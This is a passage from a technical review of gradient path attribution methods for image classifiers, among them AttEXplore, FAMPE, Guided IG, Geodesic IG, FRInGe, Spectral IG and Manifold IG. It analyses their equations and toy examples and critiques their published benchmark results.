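Equal outputs don't guarantee equal gradients either. In the linear example, setting the feature to zero leaves the gradient at $(1, 2)$, but setting the weight to zero changes it to $(0, 2)$. Attributions depend on gradients, so this difference affects the scores.

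### One iteration

The search starts at the input, $x^0 = x$, and tries to raise the classification loss $L$ for the original class. Iteration $k$ works as follows:

1. Make $N$ copies of the current point $x^k$ and add separate Gaussian noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise has standard deviation $\epsilon/255$.
2. Apply the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry edges and textures.
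3. Multiply each frequency by its own random factor, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and transform back to pixels. This gives the altered copies $z^{k,1}, \dots, z^{k,N}$.
4. Average the gradients of the loss at the copies:

$$g^k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla L(z^{k,j})$$

5. Take the sign step $d^k = \eta\, \mathrm{sign}(g^k)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and move to $x^{k+1} = x^k + d^k$.
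6. Add $g_i^k\, d_i^k$ to the score of each feature $i$.

AttEXplore uses the altered copies only to compute gradients, and the path runs through the points $x^k$. With 20 copies and 10 iterations, one image requires 200 gradient computations. The equations don't include a rule for stopping at the boundary.

The published settings do not quite fit these equations. Zhu and colleagues give $\sigma$ as 16, which would scramble the image, and $\epsilon$ as 48/255, although the formula already divides by 255. They also list a momentum and a "mask control parameter" that are not in the equations. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025) reimplements the method with $\epsilon = 48$ and $\sigma = 16/255$, which is probably close to what Zhu and colleagues intended.

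At that setting the pixel noise has a standard deviation of 0.19. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this noise moves a 224 by 224 colour image by about 73 units, more than 130 times the average distance to BIG's baseline on the standard ResNet50. Random noise is much less likely to change a classifier's decision than an attack of the same length, so many copies may keep the original class. But their gradients come from activation regions far outside the neighbourhood that BIG was designed to describe.

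### How much the copies and the path contribute

Zhu and colleagues varied the numbers of copies and steps. The table gives insertion scores at $\epsilon = 16$. The first row is a version they label "NoAttack", which presumably uses the plain gradient at each point of the path.

| Version | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No altered copies | 0.396 | 0.258 | 0.212 |
| 1 copy, 10 steps | 0.454 | 0.384 | 0.292 |
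| 20 copies, 10 steps | 0.464 | 0.402 | 0.310 |
| 60 copies, 10 steps | 0.468 | 0.404 | 0.311 |
| 20 copies, 1 step | 0.424 | 0.347 | 0.265 |

A single altered copy per step gives more than 80% of the improvement from 20 copies. Ten steps with fresh noise already provide some averaging, which may be why more copies add so little. The deletion score gets slightly worse with more copies, rising from 0.028 with one copy to 0.034 with 60 on Inception-v3. Zhu and colleagues mistakenly describe this rise as an improvement.

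The last row matters most for the dispute over paths, because with one step there is no path. The scores are the absolute values of the averaged gradient at the input, multiplied by $\eta$. This version still beats the ten-step path without perturbed copies on all three networks, so on this test perturbing the input helps more than following a search path.

### What the scores sum to

The step takes its sign from the same average that it multiplies, so the attribution simplifies to

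$$\mathrm{AttEXplore}_i(x) = \sum_k g_i^k\, d_i^k = \eta \sum_k |g_i^k|$$

No score can be negative. The same is true of BIG on a linear classifier, but here it holds for every network. Sampling noise also cannot cancel across steps, because each step adds an absolute value. Suppose a pixel has no effect on average, but its gradients at the 20 copies scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Their average will usually differ slightly from zero, and its absolute value adds about $0.18\,\eta$ on average to the pixel's score at every step.

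Zhu and colleagues derive a completeness relation in which the scores sum to the rise in loss along the path. Their derivation takes $g^k$ to be the gradient at $x^k$, but the algorithm uses the average gradient over altered copies. Yavari and colleagues, whose method has the same form, state the approximations needed. The steps must be short enough for a first-order expansion, and the averaged gradient must be close to the gradient at $x^k$. Shorter steps and more copies do not ensure the second condition, because the average converges to a different value.

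Completeness could still hold for a smoothed model, whose loss at each point is the average loss over the altered copies. If the copies differed from $x^k$ only by added noise, the average gradient would be the gradient of this smoothed loss, so completeness would hold in the limit of many copies and short steps.

Rescaling the frequencies breaks this relation. Let $T$ be the matrix that rescales them. By the chain rule, the gradient of $L(Tx)$ with respect to $x$ is $T^{\top} \nabla L(Tx)$. AttEXplore uses $\nabla L(Tx)$ without the factor $T^{\top}$. This is the same difference as the one between $(1, 2)$ and $(0, 2)$ in the linear example.

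An image of two pixels shows the result. Its two frequencies are the sum and the difference of the pixels. Let the loss be $x_1^3$, so the network ignores $x_2$, and let the search raise $x_1$ from 1 to 2 while $x_2$ stays at 1. With factors of standard deviation 0.5, no pixel noise, unlimited copies and tiny steps, the totals are:

| Quantity | Total along the path |
|---|---|
| Rise in the model's own loss | 7 |
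| Sum of AttEXplore's scores | 8.25 |
| Rise in the smoothed loss | 10 |

Completeness therefore fails for both the model and its smoothed version. Including $T^{\top}$ would restore completeness for the smoothed version, but it would also give the ignored pixel a nonzero attribution, because rescaling frequencies mixes the pixels and makes the smoothed loss depend on both of them. AttEXplore gives the ignored pixel zero attribution, as the second part of sensitivity requires.

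The discrepancy shrinks as $\sigma$ decreases. At $\sigma = 16/255$, the three totals would be 7, 7.02 and 7.05. A deep network's gradients change much more erratically than those of $x_1^3$, so its discrepancy could be far larger. Neither group reports a completeness error.

Zhu and colleagues claim that AttEXplore satisfies sensitivity and implementation invariance. For sensitivity, they argue only that the attribution must be nonzero. Yavari and colleagues point out that the search generally ends at a point that differs from the input in many features, not just one, so even exact completeness would not establish sensitivity. They accept implementation invariance if both networks receive the same random draws and are differentiable at the points used.

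### AttEXplore++: other ways to compute the gradient

In December 2024, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, kept the form of the sum but replaced the averaged gradient with the update rules of other attacks. The two most successful rules came from attacks called MIG and GRA. GRA uses gradients sampled from a neighbourhood around each point. MIG uses IG scores in place of the gradient and carries over earlier values with a momentum factor $\mu$:

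$$g^{k+1} = \mu\, g^k + \frac{\mathrm{IG}(z^k)}{\|\mathrm{IG}(z^k)\|_1}$$

After the division, the new term's absolute values sum to 1. If $g$ also sets the direction of the step, the scores from the first step sum to $\eta$ for every network and every image, so they no longer satisfy completeness. IG also needs its own baseline, which the formula doesn't specify.

AttEXplore++ uses whichever of the two rules works better on each network. Zhu and colleagues say they used MIG for Inception-v3 and ViT-B/16 and GRA for ResNet-50, VGG-16 and MaxViT-T, but the VGG-16 score they report is MIG's. On all five networks, insertion scores were better than AttEXplore's and deletion scores were worse. Choosing a rule by its insertion score and then reporting that score probably exaggerates the gain in insertion.

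They conclude that more transferable attacks give better attributions, but they report no transfer rates, and their results don't consistently support the conclusion. On MaxViT-T, plain PGD reached an insertion score of 0.540 and beat six of the seven attacks designed to transfer. The exception was GRA, which scored 0.636.

They also repeated the tests with three random seeds and found that the average scores hardly changed. This does not show that the heat map for a single image is stable, which a user would need to know.

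### FAMPE: separate frequency bands

Yavari and colleagues propose FAMPE, which splits each image's frequencies into a low band and a high band. The low band holds 90% of the image's spectral energy, excluding its average brightness. FAMPE draws separate random factors for the two bands and multiplies them by weights $\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$. The rest of the algorithm is the same as AttEXplore's.

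FAMPE's weights scale the image itself as well as the random variation. At $\alpha = 0.8$, a copy keeps about 80% of the low frequencies and 20% of the high ones, so it is dimmer and blurrier than the original. The copies are therefore not centred on the current point, as they are in AttEXplore, where the factors average 1. This makes the averaged gradient an even less certain substitute for the gradient at that point. Yavari and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not separate the effect of the weighting from that of the random variation.

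FAMPE's insertion score with the best fixed $\alpha$ for each network was 3.7% to 15.4% higher than AttEXplore's on four networks and equal on Inception-v3. FAMPE's score was within 0.0026 of AttEXplore's with the band split switched off, so the split accounts for the gain.

An optional version chooses $\alpha$ for each image by running a short insertion test, which raised the insertion score further on all five networks. Yavari and colleagues also compared the heat maps with hand-drawn boxes around the objects, using two measures on each network. Choosing $\alpha$ per image improved only three of these ten comparisons and worsened one. They warn that tuning a method on insertion can raise the insertion score without improving the map's fit to the object.

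### One network's boundary or a shared one

Averaging can change which feature gets the most credit. Suppose the margin equals $x_1$ except in a V-shaped notch, 0.02 wide and 3 deep, centred on $x_2 = 0.5$. For the input $(2, 0.4)$, the nearest boundary point is inside the notch, about 0.1 away, so BIG with an exact search attributes almost all of the margin to $x_2$. Averaging over pixel noise with standard deviation 0.19 reduces the notch's depth to about 0.06. The averaged gradient at the input is then about $(1, -0.16)$, and a sign step along it gives $x_1$ about 87% of the credit.

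The classifier does change its decision at the notch, so a user who wants to know how it could fail needs BIG's attribution. The averaged attribution is more useful for learning which feature matters over a wider range of inputs, and it depends less on whether a search finds the notch.

The averaged answer does not necessarily describe a boundary that similar networks share. Averaging removes the notch because it is narrow, whether or not other networks have it too. Transferable attacks show that separately trained networks can share weaknesses to tiny changes.

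Zhu and colleagues are inconsistent about which boundary they want to explain. The original AttEXplore paper says that attribution should rigorously explain a model under its current parameters, but the AttEXplore++ paper presents it as an advantage that the results extend beyond a single model's decisions.

AttEXplore also gives a reason based on the insertion test, which shows the network images with most of their content missing. The paper claims that this shifts the network's decision boundary, so attributions should remain valid under such shifts. Stronger disturbance improved insertion scores. Raising $\epsilon$ from 8 to 48 did so for AttEXplore on all three networks tested, and widening the neighbourhood did so for GRA on all five. This may be because gradients from heavily altered images better predict how a network responds to other heavily altered images. That is useful information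 about the network, but it reveals little about the boundary near the original image.

The FAMPE results are also evidence against a shared boundary. On the same images, the best $\alpha$ was 0.1 for MaxViT-T, 0.4 for Inception-v3, 0.7 for ResNet-50, and 0.8 for VGG-16 and ViT-B/16. Yavari and colleagues conclude that the useful frequency band depends on the model.

A direct test would be to compute attributions for several separately trained networks and check whether AttEXplore's agree across networks more closely than BIG's. Neither paper reports such a test. A user who wants the features that similar networks rely on could average the attributions of several trained networks, which avoids assuming that altered images can stand in for other models.

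## Guided, geodesic and manifold paths

AGI, IG2, MFABA and AttEXplore all take their paths from a search that starts at the input and is designed to change what the network computes. Other methods bend the path without searching for a decision boundary. Most of them keep an ordinary baseline, usually a black image, and change only the route from the baseline to the input.

### Guided Integrated Gradients

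Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues proposed Guided Integrated Gradients (Guided IG) in 2021. They blamed much of the noise in IG's heat maps on steep gradients that the straight path happens to cross. Guided IG starts at the baseline and, at each step, moves only the features with the smallest absolute gradients towards their input values. A common setting moves 10% of the features per step. The other features move later, when their gradients may have flattened.

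A classifier that is flat except near its decision boundary shows the effect. Let

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(3x_1 + 4x_2)}}$$

This output is almost 0 on one side of the line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 0$ and almost 1 on the other. It rises by almost exactly 1 from the baseline $(-1.5, 0.5)$ to the input $(1.5, -0.5)$. IG gives scores of $(1.8, -0.8)$. Guided IG moves $x_1$ first because the slope in $x_1$ is always smaller than the slope in $x_2$. Moving $x_1$ is enough to cross the boundary, so $x_1$ gets the whole score of 1. The output is flat by the time $x_2$ moves, so $x_2$ gets a score of 0.

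Guided IG removed a cancellation here, but delaying a feature's change can also make its slope steeper. For the product $x_1x_2$, with baseline $(1, 2)$ and input $(2, 3)$, the slopes at the baseline are 2 in $x_1$ and 1 in $x_2$. Guided IG therefore raises $x_2$ first, which increases the slope in $x_1$ from 2 to 3 before $x_1$ moves. The scores are $(3, 1)$, compared with IG's $(2.5, 1.5)$, so the feature with the steeper slope at the baseline gets more credit than under IG.

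*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* tests Guided IG with a black baseline. On ImageNet, Guided IG raised DiffID (the insertion score minus the deletion score) from IG's 0.159 to 0.251 for ResNet18, from 0.240 to 0.281 for VGG16 and from 0.192 to 0.303 for InceptionV3. On photographs of pet breeds, it did worse than IG for ResNet18 and VGG16 and slightly better for InceptionV3. In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) timed Guided IG at about 5 seconds per explanation, compared with 1 second for IG.

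Like IG, Guided IG with a black baseline gives black pixels zero attribution, because a pixel with the same value in the baseline and the input doesn't change along the path. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) warn in *Manifold Integrated Gradients* that a path far from the straight line may also pass through adversarial examples, whose gradients are unreliable.

### Geodesic Integrated Gradients

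Salek and Enguehard's Geodesic Integrated Gradients (Geodesic IG) is also designed to avoid steep gradients, but it chooses the whole path at once. Papers abbreviate both Guided IG and Geodesic IG to GIG, so a GIG score in a results table could belong to either.

A geodesic is a shortest path under some rule for measuring length, called a metric. Salek and Enguehard build their metric from the model's Jacobian $J$, which for a single output is the gradient written as a row:

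$$G(x) = J(x)^{\top} J(x)$$

Under this metric, a small step $\delta$ has length $|\nabla F(x) \cdot \delta|$, which is approximately the change in output that it causes. The length of a whole path is

$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \left| \nabla F(\gamma(t)) \cdot \frac{d\gamma(t)}{dt} \right| dt$$

This length adds up every rise and fall of the output along the path. No path can be shorter than $|F(x) - F(x')|$, and every path on which the output never reverses direction has exactly that length, however steep the regions it crosses. Many paths therefore tie for shortest, so the formula does not imply, as Salek and Enguehard infer, that the shortest path avoids steep regions as far as possible. They acknowledge such ties in flat regions, where the gradient is zero, but ties occur almost everywhere, because a step perpendicular to the gradient always has zero length.

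In practice they use two approximations, both of which do penalise steep regions:

1. For models with few inputs, they sample points and link each one to its nearest neighbours. The cost of a link is its ordinary length times the average size of the gradient along it. Dijkstra's algorithm then finds the cheapest chain of links from baseline to input.
2. For images, they start from the straight path and adjust its points to lower an energy, which combines each point's distance from its original position with the size of the gradient there. Stochastic variational inference, a method for fitting a simple probability distribution to a complicated one, finds likely low-energy paths.

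These costs do not match the metric. For the function $3x_1 + 4x_2$, a step of $(4, -3)$ leaves the output unchanged, so its length under the metric is zero, but its nearest-neighbour cost is $5 \times 5 = 25$. The printed energy also subtracts the gradient term, so minimising it would draw the path towards steep regions. The surrounding text describes a penalty, so the minus sign is presumably a misprint.

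In the steep classifier example, the optimal path crosses the boundary at right angles, which minimizes its distance through the steep strip. One such path runs from $(-1.5, 0.5)$ to $(-0.3, -0.4)$, crosses to $(0.3, 0.4)$, and continues to $(1.5, -0.5)$. The output changes only on the middle segment.

| Path | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum of absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (IG) | 1.8 | $-0.8$ | 2.6 |
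| Guided IG | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Crossing at right angles | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 |

The last path divides the credit 36% to 64%, as BIG does for a linear classifier with these weights. A bent path from a distant baseline can therefore reproduce BIG's division if the model is flat away from the boundary. This path gives the second feature positive credit, although that feature's overall change, from 0.5 to $-0.5$, counts against the class.

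### What No-Cancellation Completeness requires

Salek and Enguehard regard scores such as $(1.8, -0.8)$ as misleading because they are larger than the change in output they explain. They compare them to hidden offsetting entries in a ledger. To rule them out, they propose an axiom called No-Cancellation Completeness (NCC):

$$\sum_i |A_i(x)| = |F(x) - F(x')|$$

Their theorem applies to a smooth path and a continuously differentiable model whose gradient is nonzero along the path, except possibly at isolated points. If a geodesic from the baseline to the input exists, the theorem states that the path's attributions satisfy NCC if and only if the path is that geodesic.

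We can test this on the linear function $F(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(3, -1)$. Because the function is linear, every path gives scores of $(9, -4)$. Their absolute values sum to 13, but the output rises by only 5, so no path satisfies NCC. If the theorem holds, no geodesic joins these two points.

The output rises steadily along the straight path, which has length 5 under the metric, the shortest possible. The straight path is therefore a geodesic by the paper's definition, so the theorem is false.

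The proof wrongly assumes that a geodesic always moves parallel to the gradient. A path from $(0, 0)$ that did so would follow the direction $(3, 4)$ and never reach $(3, -1)$. Such a path exists only if the baseline lies on the one curve of steepest ascent or descent through the input, and a black image almost never does. When the baseline does lie on that curve, the path satisfies NCC, because each feature's contribution is its squared slope times a factor of constant sign.

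A boundary baseline can meet this condition. The nearest boundary point to $(3, -1)$ is $(2.4, -1.8)$, and the straight path from there runs in the direction $(3, 4)$. BIG's scores are $(1.8, 3.2)$, which sum to 5 and satisfy NCC. The path is straight in both cases, so the difference comes from the baseline.

The "only if" half of the theorem fails as well. With input $(3, 1)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$, every path gives $(9, 4)$, which satisfies NCC. This holds even for a path that overshoots to $(6, 2)$ and comes back, although that path is three times as long as the shortest one.

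Salek and Enguehard suggest adding a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of the ordinary metric to make the geodesic unique, and they expect the theorem to hold approximately when $\varepsilon$ is small. For a linear function, however, the geodesic is the straight line for every positive $\varepsilon$, so the scores stay at $(9, -4)$ and the gap between 13 and 5 does not shrink as $\varepsilon$ decreases.

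NCC is also of doubtful value. In the linear example, lowering the second feature from 0 to $-1$ reduces the output by 4, so $-4$ is the correct attribution. NCC would forbid counting any feature as evidence against a class whenever the class's score rises overall. For a fixed baseline, it also conflicts with the combination of linearity, completeness and the rule that unused features receive zero, because any method with all three properties must give $(9, -4)$ in this example.

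### Do the half-moons show that straight paths misattribute?

Salek and Enguehard's main demonstration uses synthetic data with two features, in which the points of each class form a crescent. They trained a small network on 8,000 of 10,000 points and explained its outputs using the baseline $(-0.5, -0.5)$. The network's output was nearly constant within each class and changed sharply at the boundary. IG nevertheless gave very different scores to points of the same class, sometimes a large positive score for one feature and a large negative one for the other. Geodesic IG's scores were much more uniform.

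They argue that the horizontal coordinate should matter equally for all points in one crescent because the output is the same for all of them, but equal outputs don't require equal attributions. Suppose a classifier has a steep boundary at $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ and the baseline is $(-1, -1)$. The inputs $(3, -1)$ and $(-1, 3)$ have the same output, but the first differs from the baseline only in $x_1$ and the second only in $x_2$. IG gives $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which is a reasonable account of these differences. BIG gives both features equal scores here, which would suit someone asking what keeps the inputs on their side of the boundary.

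To measure the effect, they rank points by the sum of their absolute scores and compute purity, the share of the top-ranked half that the network assigns to the upper crescent. They then add up purity over a range of noise levels. A perfect ranking would score 0.60 and a random one 0.30.

| Method | Total purity on half-moons |
|---|---|
| Guided IG | 0.361 |
| IG | 0.487 |
| Geodesic IG, variational | 0.504 |
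| Occlusion | 0.520 |
| Geodesic IG, nearest neighbours | 0.531 |

Occlusion, which uses no path, comes close to the best result. Purity also tests little more than NCC. A method that always attributed the whole change in output to the horizontal coordinate would satisfy NCC and achieve almost perfect purity, without showing how much each feature contributed.

The test on photographs is more informative. Salek and Enguehard used a ConvNeXt network and a black baseline on 100 images from Pascal VOC, a collection of labelled photographs. They hid the highest-scoring pixels and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. The average fall, summed over different amounts of masking, was 0.27 for Geodesic IG, 0.21 for IG and 0.20 for Guided IG. They also measured the log-odds of the class after masking, where higher is better, which were 1.44 for Geodesic IG, 1.25 for IG and 1.18 for Guided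 IG.

Salek and Enguehard report no confidence intervals. Each Geodesic IG explanation took about 14 minutes, compared with about one second for IG. The ends of the path tended to drift away from the baseline and the input towards flatter regions, so they added a penalty to hold the ends in place. Any remaining drift would mean the scores apply to a slightly different pair of images.

In one example, IG gives almost no credit to black jets in a photograph because they match the black baseline, while Geodesic IG highlights them. A bent path can give a black pixel credit by brightening it and then darkening it again. But the printed formula for Geodesic IG would give that pixel no credit, because it multiplies the summed gradients by $x_i - x'_i$, which is zero for a black pixel. The formula also sums one average gradient per segment without weighting the segments, so a two-segment path would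 give $(18, -8)$ for the linear example. The software presumably computes the ordinary path integral.

### FRInGe: a path through predictions

Martino and Tschiatschek's method, FRInGe, also uses a geodesic, but in the space of the network's predictions. The geodesic runs from the predicted probabilities for the input, $p$, to the uniform distribution, $q$, in which all classes are equally likely. FRInGe then alters the input step by step so that the network's predictions follow this geodesic.

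The route is the shortest one under the Fisher–Rao metric, a standard way to measure distance between probability distributions. Taking the square root of every probability turns a distribution into a point on a sphere, and the shortest route is an arc of a great circle. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two points, the route is

$$s(\alpha) = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{p} + \frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{q}$$

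Squaring the entries of $s(\alpha)$ gives probabilities again. With two classes and a prediction of $(0.9, 0.1)$, the halfway point is about $(0.72, 0.28)$.

To follow the route, FRInGe repeatedly solves for a change $v$ to the current image $x$ and moves to $x - \eta v$, where $\eta$ is a step size:

$$(G + \lambda I + \gamma_{\text{step}} L^{\top}L)\,v = g + \gamma_{\text{prior}} L^{\top}L\,x$$

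The vector $g$ is the gradient of the mismatch with the next point on the route, and $G$ measures how strongly small changes to the image alter the predicted distribution. The term with $\lambda$ penalises large changes. The operator $L$ measures roughness, so one $\gamma$ term favours smooth changes and the other gradually smooths the image itself. FRInGe then uses the trapezoid rule to integrate the gradient of the pre-softmax class score along the resulting path.

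The baseline is the image where the path ends. An image with a uniform prediction would lie on the decision boundary, since all its classes tie, but it would rarely be the nearest boundary point. With only two classes, every boundary point has a uniform prediction. For the earlier linear margin $3x_1 + 4x_2$ at $(3, 1)$, the path of FRInGe without smoothing would run straight to the nearest boundary point. If the class score equals the margin, FRInGe would then give the same scores as BIG, $(4.68, 8.32)$.

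With 1,000 classes, the path often stops short of a uniform prediction. Martino and Tschiatschek measure the remaining gap by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. Without a limit on the length of each image step, the divergence averaged 0.15 for ResNet-18 but 2.44 for ResNet-50. A divergence of 2.44 corresponds to a prediction spread evenly over about 90 classes. Limiting the step length made the integral more accurate but tended to widen the gap. Even with the limit, the scores for ResNet-50 missed the actual change in output by an average of 42%.

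In the main experiment, on ImageNet photographs and six networks, FRInGe did best on magnitude aligned scoring. This test restores pixels in order of attribution and checks whether the share of attribution restored rises in step with the classifier's confidence. On ResNet-18, FRInGe scored 0.597, Blur Integrated Gradients 0.577 and IG 0.443. Blur Integrated Gradients follows a path from a blurred image to the sharp one, and it led on the ordinary insertion test with 0.563 against FRInGe's 0.492. Martino and Tschiatschek point out that this test also starts from a blurred image, which may favour such a path.

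Their ablation suggests that smoothing matters more than geometry:

| Version of FRInGe | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient steps, no smoothing | 0.414 | 0.491 |
| Fisher–Rao steps, no smoothing | 0.399 | 0.477 |
| Fisher–Rao steps, image smoothing only | 0.461 | 0.581 |
| Fisher–Rao steps, both kinds of smoothing | 0.597 | 0.648 |

The figures are magnitude aligned insertion scores. Without smoothing, the Fisher–Rao steps did slightly worse than plain gradient steps, but Martino and Tschiatschek tuned the versions separately, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the geometry. In an example without smoothing or Fisher–Rao steps, the predictions changed greatly while the images looked almost the same, much as in an adversarial attack.

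FRInGe took 44 to 319 seconds per image, which is 5 to 22 times as long as IG with 300 points. A variant, FRInGe-B, needs less compute because it groups all the other classes together, which avoids the most compute-intensive calculation. FRInGe-B scored 0.601 on magnitude alignment and 0.541 on insertion for ResNet-18.

### Spectral Integrated Gradients

Spectral Integrated Gradients (Spectral IG) uses a path that depends only on the image and the baseline, not on the model. It applies singular value decomposition to each colour channel of the difference $x - x'$. This writes the channel as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of a column vector and a row vector, with a strength $\sigma_i$. In photographs, the strongest patterns usually carry broad shapes, and the weakest carry fine texture and noise.

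The path adds the strong patterns first. At fraction $\alpha$ of the way along, pattern $i$ is present at the level

$$\phi_i(\alpha) = \min\left(\max\left(\frac{\alpha - s_i}{\omega},\, 0\right),\, 1\right), \qquad s_i = (1 - \omega)\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\right)$$

The overlap $\omega$ is normally 0.4. The strongest pattern then enters between $\alpha = 0$ and $0.4$, a pattern half as strong enters between $0.3$ and $0.7$, and the weakest enter from about $0.6$ onwards. Setting $\omega$ to 1 gives the straight path.

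Adding a pattern early in the path can raise or lower its attribution, depending on the model. Suppose an image has four pixels, with value 3 at the top left, 1 at the bottom right, and black elsewhere. With a black baseline, Spectral IG raises the first pixel to its full value before changing the second. If the output is the product of the two pixels, the second receives the whole score of 3, whereas IG would give each 1.5. If the output is their sum, capped at 1, the first receives the whole score of 1, whereas IG would give them 0.75 and 0.25. Saturated networks behave more like the capped sum, which may be why broad shapes get more credit when they are added first.

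The path also treats pixels differently according to their position. Suppose the top row is $(1, 1)$ and the bottom row is $(1, 0)$. The two top pixels have equal values, but those values are split differently among the patterns. If the output is the product of the two top pixels, Spectral IG scores them about $(0.28, 0.72)$, while IG gives each 0.5. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* claims to preserve all of IG's guarantees, but its proof of symmetry covers only rotations and reflections of the whole image. In the same example, the black pixel brightens to about 0.4 before returning to 0, so it can receive a nonzero score even when the baseline is also black.

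Spectral IG had the best DiffID in seven of nine combinations of dataset and network. On ImageNet it scored 0.342, 0.374 and 0.378 on the three networks, compared with 0.159, 0.240 and 0.192 for IG. It took 1.21 seconds per image, 16% longer than IG. However, the results depend on the overlap $\omega$. On pet photographs with ResNet18, raising $\omega$ from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered DiffID from 0.521 to 0.363, below IG's 0.379.

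Another experiment changed the baseline for 500 ImageNet images and measured DiffID again:

| Method | Black | Mean colour | Blurred | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.1564 | 0.2720 | 0.3036 | 0.1471 |
| Guided IG | 0.2540 | 0.3320 | 0.2884 | 0.0780 |
| Spectral IG | 0.3453 | 0.3247 | 0.3138 | 0.0316 |

Spectral IG's test score varies much less than IG's. This does not show that its heat maps vary less, because two different maps can have the same DiffID. The table also shows that the benefit of a bent path depends on the baseline. Spectral IG scores 0.189 higher than IG with a black baseline but only 0.010 higher with a blurred one, and Guided IG scores below IG with the blurred baseline.

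### Manifold Integrated Gradients

Zaher and colleagues use a curved path because a straight one from a black image leaves the data manifold, where real photographs lie. Their method, Manifold Integrated Gradients (Manifold IG), learns the manifold with a variational autoencoder (VAE). The VAE's encoder compresses an image into a short code $z$, and its decoder $D$ turns the code back into an image.

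Manifold IG measures a path through the codes by how much the decoded image changes along it. Starting with a straight line between the codes of the baseline and the input, it adjusts the intermediate codes to reduce

$$E = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} T\, \| D(z_{k+1}) - D(z_k) \|^2$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. The decoded images form the integration path, and the attributions are ordinary path integrals along it. The adjustment runs for up to 300 rounds per image, in addition to the time needed to train the VAE.

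Zaher and colleagues use black and white baselines to compare their method with IG, and they had to add plain black and white images to the VAE's training data so that it could reproduce them. They also trained the classifiers on the VAE's reconstructions. The results therefore come from classifiers built to suit the method, and the path ends at a reconstruction of the photograph.

They used photographs of pets and flowers to measure how much the heat map changes when the input changes slightly (sensitivity) and how badly the scores predict the effect of perturbing the input (infidelity). Lower is better for both.

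| Method | Pets: sensitivity | Pets: infidelity | Flowers: sensitivity | Flowers: infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.87 | 7.65 | 0.74 | 15.26 |
| IG averaged over noisy copies | 0.42 | 4.30 | 0.38 | 9.81 |
| Manifold IG | 0.17 | 1.86 | 0.21 | 3.46 |

Zaher and colleagues also altered photographs so that IG's heat map would resemble the map for an unrelated image while the predicted class stayed the same. On pet photographs with VGG-16, the similarity between the maps before and after the attack was 0.43 for IG and 0.87 for Manifold IG, where 1 means identical. But the attack targeted IG, and they acknowledge that one designed for Manifold IG might succeed.

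These figures don't separate the effect of the curved path from the effect of the VAE. The natural comparison is the version of Enhanced Integrated Gradients that follows a straight line through the codes, but Zaher and colleagues compare it with Manifold IG only through heat maps. In the Spectral IG experiments on ImageNet, Manifold IG had DiffID scores of 0.160, 0.235 and 0.194 on the three networks, and the straight line had 0.150, 0.233 and 0.191. But those experiments adjusted the Manifold IG path for only two rounds, so it probably stayed close to the straight line.

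### Should a path stay near real data?

The argument for keeping the path near the data is that training does little to determine a network's behaviour elsewhere. For example, in suitable units, the pressure of an ideal gas equals its density times its temperature. Suppose the baseline has density, temperature and pressure all equal to 1, and the input has density 3, temperature 3 and pressure 9. Halfway along the straight path, density and temperature are both 2, so the pressure should be 4, but the path sets it to 5. Training data from real gases would contain no such state, so the model's gradients there may be arbitrary.

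A curved path that satisfies the law would avoid these states, and it can change the scores. Suppose all real data lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The straight path from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ cuts inside the circle. For the product $x_1x_2$, it gives scores of $(-0.5, 0.5)$, while the arc gives about $(-0.79, 0.79)$.

Even when a path consists entirely of real data, the scores still depend on how the model behaves off the data. Each component of the gradient measures how the output changes when one feature changes alone, and that change usually moves the input off the data. For example, a model that always returns 0 and one that returns $x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1$ agree on every real input, because both return 0 everywhere on the circle. Yet along the arc, the first model's scores are $(0, 0)$ and the second's are $(-1, 1)$. Similarly, in the gas example, the gradient for pressure at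 a valid state depends on what the model would do if pressure rose while density and temperature stayed fixed.

Salek and Enguehard object that a path restricted to plausible data may hide a classifier's biases. For example, if a classifier relies on a faint watermark that the VAE fails to reproduce, no image on Manifold IG's path will contain the watermark. This objection is strong when the goal is to find a classifier's faults. A black baseline is also a problem, because the path must then begin at an image that is not a photograph. A realistic counterfactual baseline would fit the aim of Manifold IG better.

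### These paths with a boundary baseline

None of the experiments described here starts from the nearest boundary point. Zhuo and Ge's wafer-map test comes closest, combining Guided IG's path with IG2's baseline. Martino and Tschiatschek tested FRInGe only with the uniform distribution as its target, not with a two-class tie.

Not all the reasons for bending the path would apply to a boundary baseline. Spectral IG assumes that the strongest patterns in the difference between input and baseline are the outlines of an object, but this need not hold for BIG, whose baseline on the standard ImageNet network looks identical to the input. Manifold IG has a more basic problem, which is that its VAE could decode the input and the baseline to almost the same image, leaving no path between them to integrate along. Zaher and colleagues count it as a strength that the VAE removes small adversarial changes,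 but a boundary baseline differs from the input only by such a change.

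## How the methods compare in tests

Some published tests check whether a heat map falls on the labelled object. Others alter the image and measure how the classifier's output responds. BIG, competing methods and plain IG each score best on some of these tests, so interpreting the results requires knowing what makes a heat map score well on each test.

### Finding the labelled object

Wang and colleagues tested BIG on the same 1,500 ImageNet photographs as in their alignment experiment. Each photograph comes with a bounding box around the labelled object, and they kept only those whose box covered less than 80% of the image. They used four measures, the last two of their own devising:

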